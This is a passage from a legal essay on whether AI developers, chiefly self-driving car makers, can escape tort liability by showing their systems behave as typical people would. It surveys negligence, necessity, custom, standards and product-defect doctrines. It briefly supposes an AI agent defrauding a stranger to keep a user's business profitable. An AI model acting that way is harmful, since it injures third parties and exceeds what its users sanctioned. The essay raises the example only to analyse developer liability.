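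The doctrine allows for both physical and human limits, but only the physical ones apply to a machine. Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, gives the example of a child who runs in front of a car. The driver might not be liable today if a reasonable driver could not have stopped in time. A company can similarly argue that no car could have stopped in the distance available, but it can't argue that its software panicked or that its engineers had only a second to think.

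The company would also struggle to show that the emergency was unexpected. Brake failure surprises a driver, but the survey the company offers in its defence is good evidence that it foresaw the problem.

A driver who foresees an emergency usually acts before it starts. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* discusses a crash involving a Waymo self-driving taxi during a school drop-off in Santa Monica. Double-parked cars, a crossing guard and children were in view, so a careful human would have slowed down before any child ran out. If the taxi didn't, its reaction time may compare well with a human's even though a careful driver would have avoided the emergency.

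The doctrine also creates a problem for companies that train cars on recordings of real drivers, which might otherwise seem better evidence than a survey. In an emergency, many drivers freeze, brake late or swerve without looking. Courts forgive some of these reactions because the driver had no time to do better. But a company that copies them had time to choose a better response, and its choice applies to every car in its fleet.

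Developers can also face emergencies. Suppose a company learns that its latest update makes cars ignore stop signs, and it has minutes to decide whether to shut down the fleet, which would strand some passengers on motorways. Its engineers could fairly invoke the emergency doctrine for that decision, unless careless testing of the update had caused the emergency.

### Necessity

The defence of necessity seems more promising for a developer because it doesn't require a rushed decision. It allows a person to do something that would otherwise be wrongful, usually to someone else's property, to prevent a greater harm. A company could argue that it compared the possible harms calmly and chose the smaller one. If swerving into the wall would probably have killed the passenger, the pedestrian's broken legs look like the lesser evil, and the company could argue this without a survey.

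But necessity often doesn't remove the duty to pay. In *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship battered the dock. Minnesota's Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently, but still made the shipowner pay because it had saved its ship at the dock owner's expense. A company whose machine saves its customer by harming a pedestrian is in much the same position.

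Courts are also much more reluctant to accept the defence when the victim is a person. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), English judges rejected it for two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy to survive. That murder case is very different from a car hitting a pedestrian after its brakes fail, but a company that decides in advance to sacrifice a bystander for its customer should still expect judges to be wary of the defence.

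The English case *Rigby v Chief Constable of Northamptonshire* (1985) is closer to the company's situation. Police fired a canister of CS gas into a gun shop to drive out an armed man, and the shop burned down. The judge accepted necessity as a defence for firing the canister but held the police liable in negligence for firing it without firefighting equipment on hand. A court could likewise accept that the car had to hit somebody and still hold the company liable for failing to prepare for a brake failure.

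### Proposals to judge the machine

Some scholars would have courts judge the machine's conduct directly. Abbott thinks the law treats drivers and suppliers of machines unfairly differently. A driver who injures someone usually has to pay only if he was negligent, but the supplier of a machine that causes the same injury probably faces strict liability, which means the supplier has to pay even if it was careful. Abbott thinks this discourages companies from replacing drivers with safer machines.

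Abbott proposes that a supplier who proves its software is safer on average than a person should face only negligence liability. The court would then compare the computer's act with what a reasonable person would have done, ignoring how well the company had designed the software. If the act was negligent, the supplier would pay. He reasons that a victim cares how the computer acted, not what it was "thinking". Strict liability could return if later evidence showed the software was less safe than the supplier had predicted. In his example, Tesla predicts one death per 200 million miles and plaintiffs prove one per 50 million.

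Abbott's proposal gives the company's survey a larger role than any other scholarly proposal here. A car that drove exactly like an average human would fail his safety test, since it would be no safer than a person. But a car could have much better sensors and reflexes than any driver and copy public opinion only in dilemmas. Its maker could then pass the test and argue that a reasonable person would also have stayed on course.

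The company might still have to pay the pedestrian. Abbott limits his rule to work that a person could do in the machine's place, such as driving. Nobody can do the work of a brake, so the brakes would remain under strict liability, and her lawyer would sue over them.

Abbott also expects the comparison with people to become obsolete. Once machines are safer and practical to use, he would judge human drivers against them. Suppose a driver going 40 miles an hour hits a child who ran out 150 feet ahead. If the same model of car stops in about 100 feet when software drives it, the driver would be liable, even if no human could have stopped. Courts would eventually judge machines against other machines too, comparing a self-driving Audi's stopping time with those of self-driving Volvos. A company could then show that its car did what most people would do, but courts would no longer apply that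 standard even to people.

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) proposes the reasonable person as a target for engineers, not as a rule for assigning liability. Researchers usually count an AI system's mistakes. Rane wants them also to ask whether a reasonable person might make the same mistakes, because people can anticipate and work around those. She too distinguishes the reasonable person from the average one, so a system fitted to average conduct would miss her target. Developers aiming for it would need different data, such as people's judgments about which drivers had been careful.

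Rane also argues that erratic behaviour should not excuse an AI model and its "human handlers", just as it does not excuse a person. This leaves open what the handlers must have done wrong. One of her examples is a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for false information from its chatbot. Rane takes the case to show that what matters is how a reasonable customer would understand the chatbot's words. But the tribunal also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and it rejected what it took to be a suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. So the tribunal judged the company's conduct as well as the chatbot's words, although Air Canada deployed the chatbot and did not necessarily develop it.

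### Diamantis's moving average

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) argues that comparing machines with reasonable people sets the bar too low, because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. Comparing machines only with each other often isn't possible, because there are too few of them. He would instead compare each system's injury rate with the combined rate for all people and machines doing the same activity. A system with a higher rate would count as negligent.

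Suppose that people drive 90 million miles in a year and cause 4 injuries per million miles, while self-driving cars drive 10 million miles and cause 2 per million. The combined rate is

(90 × 4 + 10 × 2) / 100 = 3.8 injuries per million miles.

A new company whose cars match the human rate of 4 would therefore fail. If the rates stay the same but machines take over more of the driving, the bar drops further:

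| Machines' share of all miles | Combined injuries per million miles | New fleet with a rate of 4 | New fleet with a rate of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | Fails | Passes |
| 40% | 3.2 | Fails | Passes |
| 60% | 2.8 | Fails | Fails |
| 90% | 2.2 | Fails | Fails |

The table assumes that the new fleet is too small to affect the combined rate. Better machines would also lower the combined rate used as the standard. If their rate fell from 2 to 1 when they drove 60% of the miles, the combined rate would fall from 2.8 to 2.2.

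However, the standard becomes stricter only if other companies' machines are safer than people. Suppose one company owns every self-driving car, and its cars match the human rate of 4. The combined rate is then also 4, so the company meets the standard. Because its own results count towards the average, a company without rivals only needs to be no worse than human drivers, whatever its share of the miles.

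Diamantis says his rule encourages firms to release every algorithm that makes people safer overall, and no others. The figures above suggest an exception. Replacing human drivers with a fleet that has a rate of 3.9 would prevent one injury every 10 million miles, but the fleet would fail the test if the combined rate were 3.8.

For the pedestrian, the bigger problem is that the rule ignores what happened in her crash. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, a 2024 interview about an earlier draft, Diamantis accepted that a company whose cars beat the baseline would not be liable even if one of them malfunctioned and killed someone. The company's survey wouldn't matter either, because if a car must injure either one pedestrian or one passenger, both choices add one injury to the total. Copying the majority's choice could help or hurt the company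 only when the choices cause different numbers of injuries.

### Putting the developer back in the picture

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, objects to all these ways of judging the machine. He writes about foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents, and argues that courts should judge whether their developers behaved reasonably.

In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user asks a model whether a mushroom is safe to eat, the model says yes, and the user is poisoned. If the model made up the answer, a court might compare it to a careless professional. But if the model took the answer from a database that its developer had supplied, a court that judged the model would have to decide whether it should have trusted its developer. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be absurd to clear the developer because the model had behaved sensibly with bad information.

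Judging the model's choice could also distort developers' safety decisions. Suppose a developer can either train a model to refuse suspicious requests for help with hacking or check users' identities before giving them access to a version that helps readily. Checking identities might prevent more harm. But if the developer has to pay whenever its model is "negligent", it has a reason to prefer the model that refuses, which will look more careful in court.

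Ramakrishnan criticises statistical baselines, including Diamantis's, on different grounds. If nearly all doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, comparing its error rate with theirs amounts to comparing the model with itself. For many other tasks, there is no obvious group to compare a model with. He imagines a general assistant that malfunctions while running a smart home and burns the house down, and asks what the human equivalent would be. These objections are weaker for cars, since people have driven a great many miles and governments count the crashes, but much stronger for a chatbot whose developer says it gives the advice most people would give.

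His own proposal does compare the model's conduct with a human's, but mainly to help plaintiffs. A plaintiff who claims negligence normally needs some evidence that the defendant was careless before a jury can decide the case. With an advanced AI model, this may require an expert witness. Ramakrishnan worries that many of the experts have worked for the leading developers and may still own shares in them or rely on them for access to models. He would let a plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model had behaved much as a human criminal or intentional wrongdoer would, or had clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety. The jury could then find the developer negligent, but would not have to.

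Courts already reason similarly about accidents that don't usually happen unless somebody was careless, and about products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan would also extend developers' duties to some harms that negligence law mostly ignores. For example, if a user tells an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, the agent might defraud a stranger to do it. Negligence law generally gives the stranger no claim against a careless developer for purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan would allow that claim, partly because the developer made the agent that committed the fraud.

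Under his approach, a model acting like a criminal is evidence against its developer, but acting like an ordinary person does not clear the developer. The injured pedestrian might not be able to use the shortcut to a jury based on the car's steering, since most people would not call a driver who stayed on course a criminal. She would have a better argument about the brakes, which people can legitimately expect to work. Even if the company defeated the shortcut, it could still lose the case if she found evidence that its engineers had ignored warnings about the brakes.

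Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), agree that courts can resolve many disputes about self-driving cars and chatbots by asking whether the defendant's conduct was objectively reasonable, without working out how the AI reached its decision. But they doubt that one rule will suit every use of AI, and would apply negligence to some uses and product liability or strict liability to others. That seems sensible, because a court can learn a good deal from injury rates about a fleet of cars but very little about an agent that books travel, writes software and answers medical questions.

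### Bills that use a human standard

The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) would have written the comparison with human conduct into law. It covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have been strictly liable for certain injuries to non-users if the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime in "an adult human of sound mind". A developer could have escaped strict liability by proving that the model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. The pedestrian could still have sued for ordinary negligence, although a car's software would probably have been too small for the bill to cover.

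The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) would have applied to AI systems of any size and made the defence far stronger. It would have made meeting the human standard of care an "absolute defense to liability, including liability under the common law or existing statutes". The pedestrian would lose even if she proved that the company had skipped its safety tests, as long as the company could show that the car had driven as a careful human would.

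That is close to a statutory version of the typical-conduct defence, but the test is still the standard of care, not average conduct. A survey would therefore be no more decisive than in an ordinary negligence case. The standard of care for human drivers allows for panic in emergencies, and the bill leaves unclear whether a car that cannot panic would get the same allowance. The bill also doesn't define the "covered model" to which the defence applies, though the 2025 version did.

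The defence in the 2026 bill seems at odds with the sponsors' original aim. Senator Victoria Gu said in a Rhode Island General Assembly statement that the 2025 legislation would hold developers responsible for accidental harm and so encourage them to take precautions. Neither version became law. On March 26, a committee recommended holding the 2026 bill for further study, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026), and *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI, crypto* (Castro, 2026) lists it among the year's failures.

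California and New York have passed laws that use comparisons with human crimes to identify dangers AI developers must prepare for. Ramakrishnan writes that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks. These include a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. New York's RAISE Act requires safety protocols against similar conduct. Under both laws, developers must prepare for these dangers even if their models resemble law-abiding people.

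California also prohibits defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, under the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which the governor approved that October. The Legislature's analysts noted that no court had yet tested this argument and that defendants could still contest negligence in other ways. The car company could therefore still tell a Californian jury that staying on course was reasonable, but it could not avoid liability by saying that the car made the choice on its own.

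## Does following common practice or an official standard protect a developer?

Besides its survey of the public, the car company could point to what other car makers do, a technical standard, or a law it obeyed. These arguments compare the company with its competitors or with a written rule, whereas the typical-conduct defence compares its car with ordinary people. If every car maker trained its software on surveys, the company could claim to have followed industry custom. The survey wouldn't prove that, since it records the public's views and not what engineers do.

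### Custom

Judge Learned Hand wrote the leading American decision on custom, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. At about midnight on March 8, 1928, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, in fair weather. By noon the next day they were in a gale off New Jersey. One barge in each tow leaked, its pumps failed and it sank. The barges' owner blamed the tugs, and the owners of the coal blamed both the tugs and the barges.

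A radio station at Arlington had forecast stronger winds, and the masters of several other tows received the forecast and took shelter. The Montrose and the Hooper missed it because their only radios, which belonged to crew members, were broken. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and only one line of coastal carriers equipped its tugs with them.

Hand found the tugs liable anyway (and the barges too, because of their pumps). He accepted that prudent practice is usually common practice. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A good radio was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection to the barges.

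A whole trade can be negligent because its members may all have the same reason to neglect other people's safety. A tug owner pays for the radio, but much of the loss in a storm falls on the owners of the barges and coal. Custom is better evidence of reasonable care when the people who follow it also bear the risk. Car makers sell to passengers, not pedestrians, so a custom of putting passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians' could spread through the whole industry without anyone showing that it was reasonable.

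Hand's principle is wider than his case required. He noted that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and others didn't, and said that in such a case the court could at least side with those who had thought the device necessary. That remark may be more dangerous to the car company than the principle, because if a single competitor fits a backup brake, the pedestrian's lawyer can argue that the competitor was right and everyone else was too slack.

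### Professional practice

For most of the twentieth century, American courts made an exception for doctors. A doctor who treated a patient in the customary way was not negligent, even if the custom was poor. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, gives two reasons. Judges thought that jurors should not condemn treatments that most doctors used, and they trusted doctors to put patients' interests before their own income. Arizona's Supreme Court used the second reason to explain why doctors may set their own standard of care but automotive engineers may not.

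Peters thinks doctors didn't deserve so much trust. Cancer specialists were once so sure of radical mastectomy, a drastic breast surgery, that they prevented clinical trials of it for decades while thousands of women underwent an operation he calls worthless. He adds that expert witnesses often can't know what share of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, so establishing the custom might take a national survey. By 2000, about 40% of states had begun judging doctors by what a reasonable doctor would have done.

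English law can protect a doctor even when most colleagues would have acted differently. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a hospital gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without muscle relaxants or restraints, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors disagreed about whether to use either precaution. The hospital won after the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors reject it.

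The House of Lords added a limit in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A doctor had failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, and the boy suffered brain damage and later died. Experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway. The claim failed, but Lord Browne-Wilkinson said a judge may, in rare cases, reject professional opinion that does not stand up to logical analysis.

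In 2015, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the UK Supreme Court stopped using the Bolam test to decide which risks a doctor must tell a patient about. It reasoned that medical skill alone cannot determine which risks a patient should run. Engineering skill likewise cannot determine whether a car should endanger its passenger or a pedestrian, so deferring to experts on that choice seems hard to justify.

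The American Law Institute, the body of judges, professors and lawyers that writes the *Restatements*, approved a new standard for medical malpractice in May 2024. Section 5 of the approved draft, quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025), defines reasonable medical care as the "care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Doctors still supply the standard, but it now depends on what they consider competent instead of what they usually do. According to a comment on the section that Peters quotes, a doctor cannot escape liability by showing that many others provide similarly deficient care.

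The Institute did not go as far as letting juries overrule the profession's own view of competence. In *Helling v Carey* (1974), a Washington court had found an eye specialist negligent for not testing a 32-year-old woman for the glaucoma that destroyed her sight. Specialists did not routinely test patients under 40, whose risk was one in 25,000. The Institute's comment describes the decision as anomalous. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) warn doctors that many courts will, for now, still rely heavily on prevailing practice.

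AI developers have a weak claim to similar deference. Jurors may find an AI system as hard to judge as a cancer treatment, so the first reason for trusting doctors' customs applies here too. The second reason doesn't apply, at least if Arizona's court was right about automotive engineers. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, add that courts mostly apply the professional standard to self-regulating professions. AI developers don't need a licence to build a model, so they can't lose one for causing harm, as doctors can.

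An English developer might do better, because the judge in *Bolam* spoke of any "special skill or competence" and later courts have applied his test to other skilled work. The developer could call engineers to testify that a responsible body of their colleagues approves of designing cars to follow public opinion. The public's own approval would not meet the test. Under *Bolitho*, the judge could also ask those engineers why public opinion is a sensible way to decide whom a car should hit.

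### Technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, often written by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Hurwitz and Lu collected 107 relevant cases from the legal database Westlaw to find out how American courts treat such standards. They summarised each case and used ChatGPT to help look for patterns and write a first draft, which Hurwitz then revised. They don't claim that the collection is comprehensive. It is good evidence of the arguments that courts accept, but not of how often defendants win with them.

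Hurwitz and Lu found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that breaking one is rarely enough by itself to prove a claim. Courts consider what the standard is being used to prove, whether it covers the defendant and the risk, and when it was issued. One court refused to treat a 1975 electrical standard as proof of what the industry had known in 1974. Another let a plaintiff cite a standard newer than the machine in question to show that a safer design had been feasible. A developer could therefore comply with every current standard and still have a later one used as evidence that it could have done better.

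A standard may help a company explain its product without protecting it from liability. In *Benavides v Tesla* (2025), a case about a fatal crash, the judge let Tesla rely on an industry classification under which its driver-assistance system needed constant human supervision. The jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million.

Standards for AI are also unusually new. Hurwitz and Lu argue that an industry's practices deserve weight when they reflect years of learning from accidents, and that AI standards have come before most of that learning. Several of the best-known standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set out how an organisation should find, test and document risks. The car company could use them to show that it had run its survey and safety tests in an orderly way, but a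 jury could not use them to decide whether the car should have stayed on course.

A company's own written policies can also count against it. Courts may treat a departure from them as evidence of negligence if it increased the risk. If the company had promised to test every software update on a closed track but skipped the test before the crash, the pedestrian could use the broken promise to support a negligence claim.

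### Legislation

Obeying a safety law usually helps a company show that it took care, but does not make it immune from liability. Under the federal vehicle safety statute, complying with the statute's standards does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, which judges develop case by case. A regulator sets a minimum, and a jury can decide that a careful company would have done more.

Some states have gone further. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the federal safety standard for the risk in question. But in *Toyota v Reavis* (2021), a Texas court let the plaintiffs overcome that presumption with evidence that a federal standard was inadequate to protect the public. A Michigan law gave makers of federally approved drugs almost complete protection from liability until the legislature repealed it in 2023.

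Pre-emption can end a case. Most injury claims in the United States arise under state law, and federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. In *Geier v American Honda* (2000), the driver of a 1987 Honda argued that the company should have fitted an airbag. The federal rule at the time deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, so the Supreme Court held that a state court could not in effect require airbags.

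The Supreme Court does not infer pre-emption merely because an agency regulates a product closely. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), it blocked claims over a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration had approved, because a statute expressly overrides state requirements for devices. No such provision covered drugs, and in *Wyeth v Levine* (2009) the Court allowed a claim over a drug label that the same agency had approved. On this reasoning, a general approval of the company's cars would not defeat the pedestrian's claim. The company would need a regulator to have deliberately left the choice between passenger and pedestrian to manufacturers, in a rule like the one in *Geier*.

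AI companies may prefer a safe harbour, a legal promise that anyone who meets stated conditions will not be liable. Existing and proposed versions differ in which claims they cover:

- **European Union:** Under the AI Act, a company that follows officially recognised standards benefits from a presumption that it has met the Act's own requirements. This does not settle whether it owes an injured person compensation, though European product law separately exempts some defects that result from mandatory legal requirements.
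- **Texas:** The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to some companies that discover their own violations and substantially follow a framework such as NIST's. It protects them from the state's attorney general, who enforces the Act, and not from an injured person's negligence claim.
- **US Congress:** Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would shield developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, provided that the developers publish specified information about them. A bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.
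- **Rhode Island:** The 2026 bill that would have cleared any developer whose system met the human standard of care failed.

None of these would defeat the pedestrian's claim. Hurwitz and Lu expect American courts to keep treating AI standards as evidence unless legislators clearly tell them otherwise.

### When the majority is prejudiced

Legislators can also remove a defence. In 1967, Celio Diaz applied to Pan American World Airways for a job as a flight attendant, and the airline rejected him because it hired only women. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits sex discrimination in employment unless a person's sex is a genuine qualification "reasonably necessary" to the business. The trial judge ruled for Pan Am. He accepted that passengers overwhelmingly preferred women, that women were on average better at reassuring and serving them, and that the airline had no practical way to identify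 the few men who would do as well.

In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways, Inc.* (1971), Judge Tuttle, writing for an appeals court, reversed that decision. An airline's essential task is to carry passengers safely, and nobody had suggested that men would endanger them. Pan Am already employed 283 male stewards on some foreign flights. Tuttle thought it would be "totally anomalous" to let customers' prejudices decide whether discrimination was lawful, because the Act was largely meant to overcome those prejudices. Customers' preferences could count only if the airline could not otherwise perform its primary function.

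Suppose an airline buys software that ranks applicants by how highly passengers are likely to rate them. The developer trains it on past ratings, in which passengers tended to mark men down. The better the software fits those ratings, the more closely it will reproduce that tendency. After *Diaz*, the airline could not defend a rule against men by proving that the software had predicted passengers' opinions correctly. It could not rely on averages either, since Tuttle held that Pan Am could not exclude all men just because most might perform inadequately.

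Pan Am's policy was explicit, but software could disadvantage men without being given an applicant's sex, for example by penalising membership of a men's rugby club. That would lead to a different kind of discrimination claim, in which the employer would have to show that its selection method was job-related and necessary. The developer might face a claim as well as the airline. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant's claim against a maker of hiring software proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

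The Civil Rights Act's rules on employment don't apply to car crashes, so *Diaz* would not decide the pedestrian's case. But it suggests how a judge might rule if a law prohibited cars from acting on the preferences that Moral Machine participants showed for women over men or executives over the homeless. Proof that most people share a preference would not excuse breaking a law passed to stop people acting on it. A preference for saving more lives is easier to defend, because it concerns safety. The judges in *Levin v. Delta Air Lines Inc*, a later case about an airline's policy on pregnancy, drew a similar distinction between passengers' safety and their presumed liking for attractive attendants.

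### What sways jurors

Under most of these doctrines, a jury must still decide whether the company took reasonable care, and typical conduct seems to influence jurors strongly. In *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Prentice and Koehler (2003) gave 211 students a written case about a cancer patient who had died. Depending on the version, her doctor had chosen a conventional or an unconventional treatment, and had either switched her to it or kept her on it. In every version, three credible experts testified that the other treatment would have given her a normal, cancer-free life.

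In a second experiment, 92 people considered a case about a financial adviser whose client had brought him $1 million of inherited shares. The adviser either kept the shares or replaced them, and the resulting portfolio was either conventional or unconventional. Within a year, it was worth $300,000.

| Share of participants who found negligence | Conventional choice | Unconventional choice |
|---|---|---|
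| Doctor switched the treatment | 48% | 68% |
| Doctor kept the treatment | 50% | 62% |
| Adviser replaced the shares | 45% | 68% |
| Adviser kept the shares | 48% | 57% |

Whether the defendant's choice was conventional made a significant difference, but whether the defendant had acted or left things alone did not overall. The effect of convention remained when the students in the first experiment deliberated in groups of three to six. Of these groups, 76% found against the unconventional doctor and 50% against the conventional one. Prentice and Koehler call this a normality bias. They suggest that an unusual choice makes it easy to think "if only he had done the usual thing", and that people treat what others do as a guide to what is right.

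Following common practice gives defendants a large advantage, but about half the participants still found the conventional defendants negligent. The advantage also depends on what jurors regard as normal. They may see a car staying in its lane as normal, but not a company deciding years in advance whom its cars will hit, even if the company bases that decision on a survey.

AI advice may come to affect what jurors expect of professionals. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 remained after comprehension checks and other exclusions. Participants read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed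 the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts.

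| AI's advice | Dose the doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who departed from both standard care and the AI's advice. Following standard care alone protected doctors less than a rule based purely on custom would predict. In the 2020 experiment, participants rated a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice lower than one who gave the unusual dose on its advice. When Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found no meaningful difference between the ratings of those two doctors in any group.

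According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI use may have been a factor.

These experiments measured how people judge doctors, and they give developers little reassurance. In every scenario where the doctor accepted the AI's advice, the advice was wrong and the patient was harmed as a result. If jurors excuse the doctor for trusting the system, they may be more willing to blame the company that built it.

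## Can a product be defective if it chooses as most people would?

Even if a jury decides that the car company took reasonable care, the pedestrian can still sue over the car itself. Under product liability law, her lawyer doesn't have to prove that the engineers did anything wrong, only that a defect in the car caused her injuries.

### Judging the car instead of the company

California's Supreme Court did much to create this kind of liability. In *Escola v Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. She won on a negligence theory, but Justice Roger Traynor wrote separately that she shouldn't have had to rely on negligence. Wagner (2024) explains in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* that Traynor's main argument was that an injury falls heavily on the person who suffers it, whereas a manufacturer can insure against it and add the cost to its prices. The court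 adopted strict liability in *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a power tool threw a piece of wood at its owner's head.

The typical-conduct defence is poorly suited to this kind of claim. The survey is evidence that the company tried in good faith to choose fairly, but that doesn't make the car safer. In *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), the same court held that a manufacturer that had taken every reasonable precaution could still be liable if the jury, with hindsight, found the design unsafe.

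But a car is not defective merely because it hurt someone. If a brake hose cracked because the factory made it badly, the car has a manufacturing defect, since it differs from the company's plans. The pedestrian could then win without anyone discussing how the car steered. The decision to stay on course is different, because every car in the fleet would do the same. She would have to prove a design defect, and a court can't use the company's plans to judge whether the plans themselves were bad. It needs some other standard, and Wagner observes that the definition of a defect brings back much of the analysis used in negligence cases. What most people do or approve could therefore become relevant again.

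### What consumers expect

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The company could argue that most people think a car in this situation should stay on course, so a car that stays on course behaves as they expect.

This confuses what people want a car to do after its brakes fail with how safe they expect the car to be. Survey respondents were told that the brakes had failed and somebody would get hurt, but they may well expect a car's brakes to work. In *Soule v General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court gave sudden brake failure in a car leaving the dealership as an example of something that ordinary consumers know should not happen.

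*Soule* would also make the survey hard to use. The court reserved the consumer expectations test for dangers that jurors can judge from everyday experience, and it ruled that experts may not tell jurors what ordinary consumers expect of such products. A statistician presenting the survey would come close to doing that. If the design question is too technical for this test, as one about steering software might be, jurors in California weigh the design's risks against its benefits instead.

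The pedestrian was not a consumer of the car. In *Elmore v American Motors* (1969), the court extended strict liability to bystanders and suggested that they deserve more protection than buyers, who can choose a reputable brand. A survey of likely buyers would therefore leave out some of the people the car could injure.

The test can protect a dangerous design. Nobody expects a convertible to protect them in a rollover as well as a car with a steel roof would. If everyone knew that the company's cars followed other vehicles as closely as the average driver does, a court might find them no more dangerous than expected. The company's advertising could undo this advantage, because buyers who had read that the software never gets tired or distracted would expect it to drive better than the average person.

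### Comparing the car with a safer design

Many American courts use a risk-utility test, which compares the design with a safer one. Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". This comparison resembles the Hand formula, but the plaintiff usually has to identify a specific design the company could have used.

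Suppose the company trains its cars on recordings of ordinary drivers, so that they keep the mean distance from cyclists and other cars. For every 100 million miles, these cars cause 5 injuries. A wider margin would cause 3. Each injury costs $200,000, and the wider margin costs $250,000 over the same distance, mostly because journeys take longer. The change would save

(5 − 3) × $200,000 = $400,000

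in injuries, which is more than it costs. The design that copies typical driving therefore fails the test. Adding an even wider margin shows how far the test goes:

| Design, per 100 million miles | Injuries | Cost of injuries | Cost of extra margin | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human margin | 5 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Wider margin | 3 | $600,000 | $250,000 | $850,000 |
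| Widest margin | 2.5 | $500,000 | $400,000 | $900,000 |

The company does not have to build the safest car possible. Moving from the wider margin to the widest would prevent another $100,000 in injuries but cost another $150,000.

This calculation does not depend on how many people drive with the average margin. To defend its design, the company would have to show that the wider margin prevents fewer than 1.25 injuries or costs more than $400,000. Typical conduct might be evidence of the cost, because if drivers keep small gaps to save time, they presumably value that time. However, the person who saves the time is usually not the cyclist who gets hit.

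Drivers may also keep small gaps because judging distances for hours is tiring. A computer with good sensors doesn't tire, so it may easily keep a wider gap that would be too much to ask of a person. Showing that competitors also copied human drivers wouldn't help the company, because an alternative design can be reasonable even if no manufacturer has adopted it, according to the *Restatement*'s commentary.

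Average human conduct could be more useful to a plaintiff. Suppose another company tunes its cars for speed, and they follow other vehicles more closely than people do. An injured cyclist could propose software modeled on ordinary drivers as the alternative design. If the company had once sold such software, it would have difficulty claiming that the design was impractical.

The pedestrian's alternative design is a car that swerves. One person gets hurt either way, so the comparison depends on how badly. If airbags would have left the passenger with bruises, staying on course looks defective even if 90% of respondents chose it. If the wall would probably have killed the passenger, staying on course looks reasonable even if most respondents rejected it. Respondents to a survey like the Moral Machine can't weigh such probabilities, because it presents every outcome as certain. The *Restatement*'s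 commentary lists consumers' expectations among the factors courts may consider, so the survey might still get some weight. It would not help the company against the pedestrian's other proposal, the $60 backup brake that would have prevented $100 of expected harm per car.

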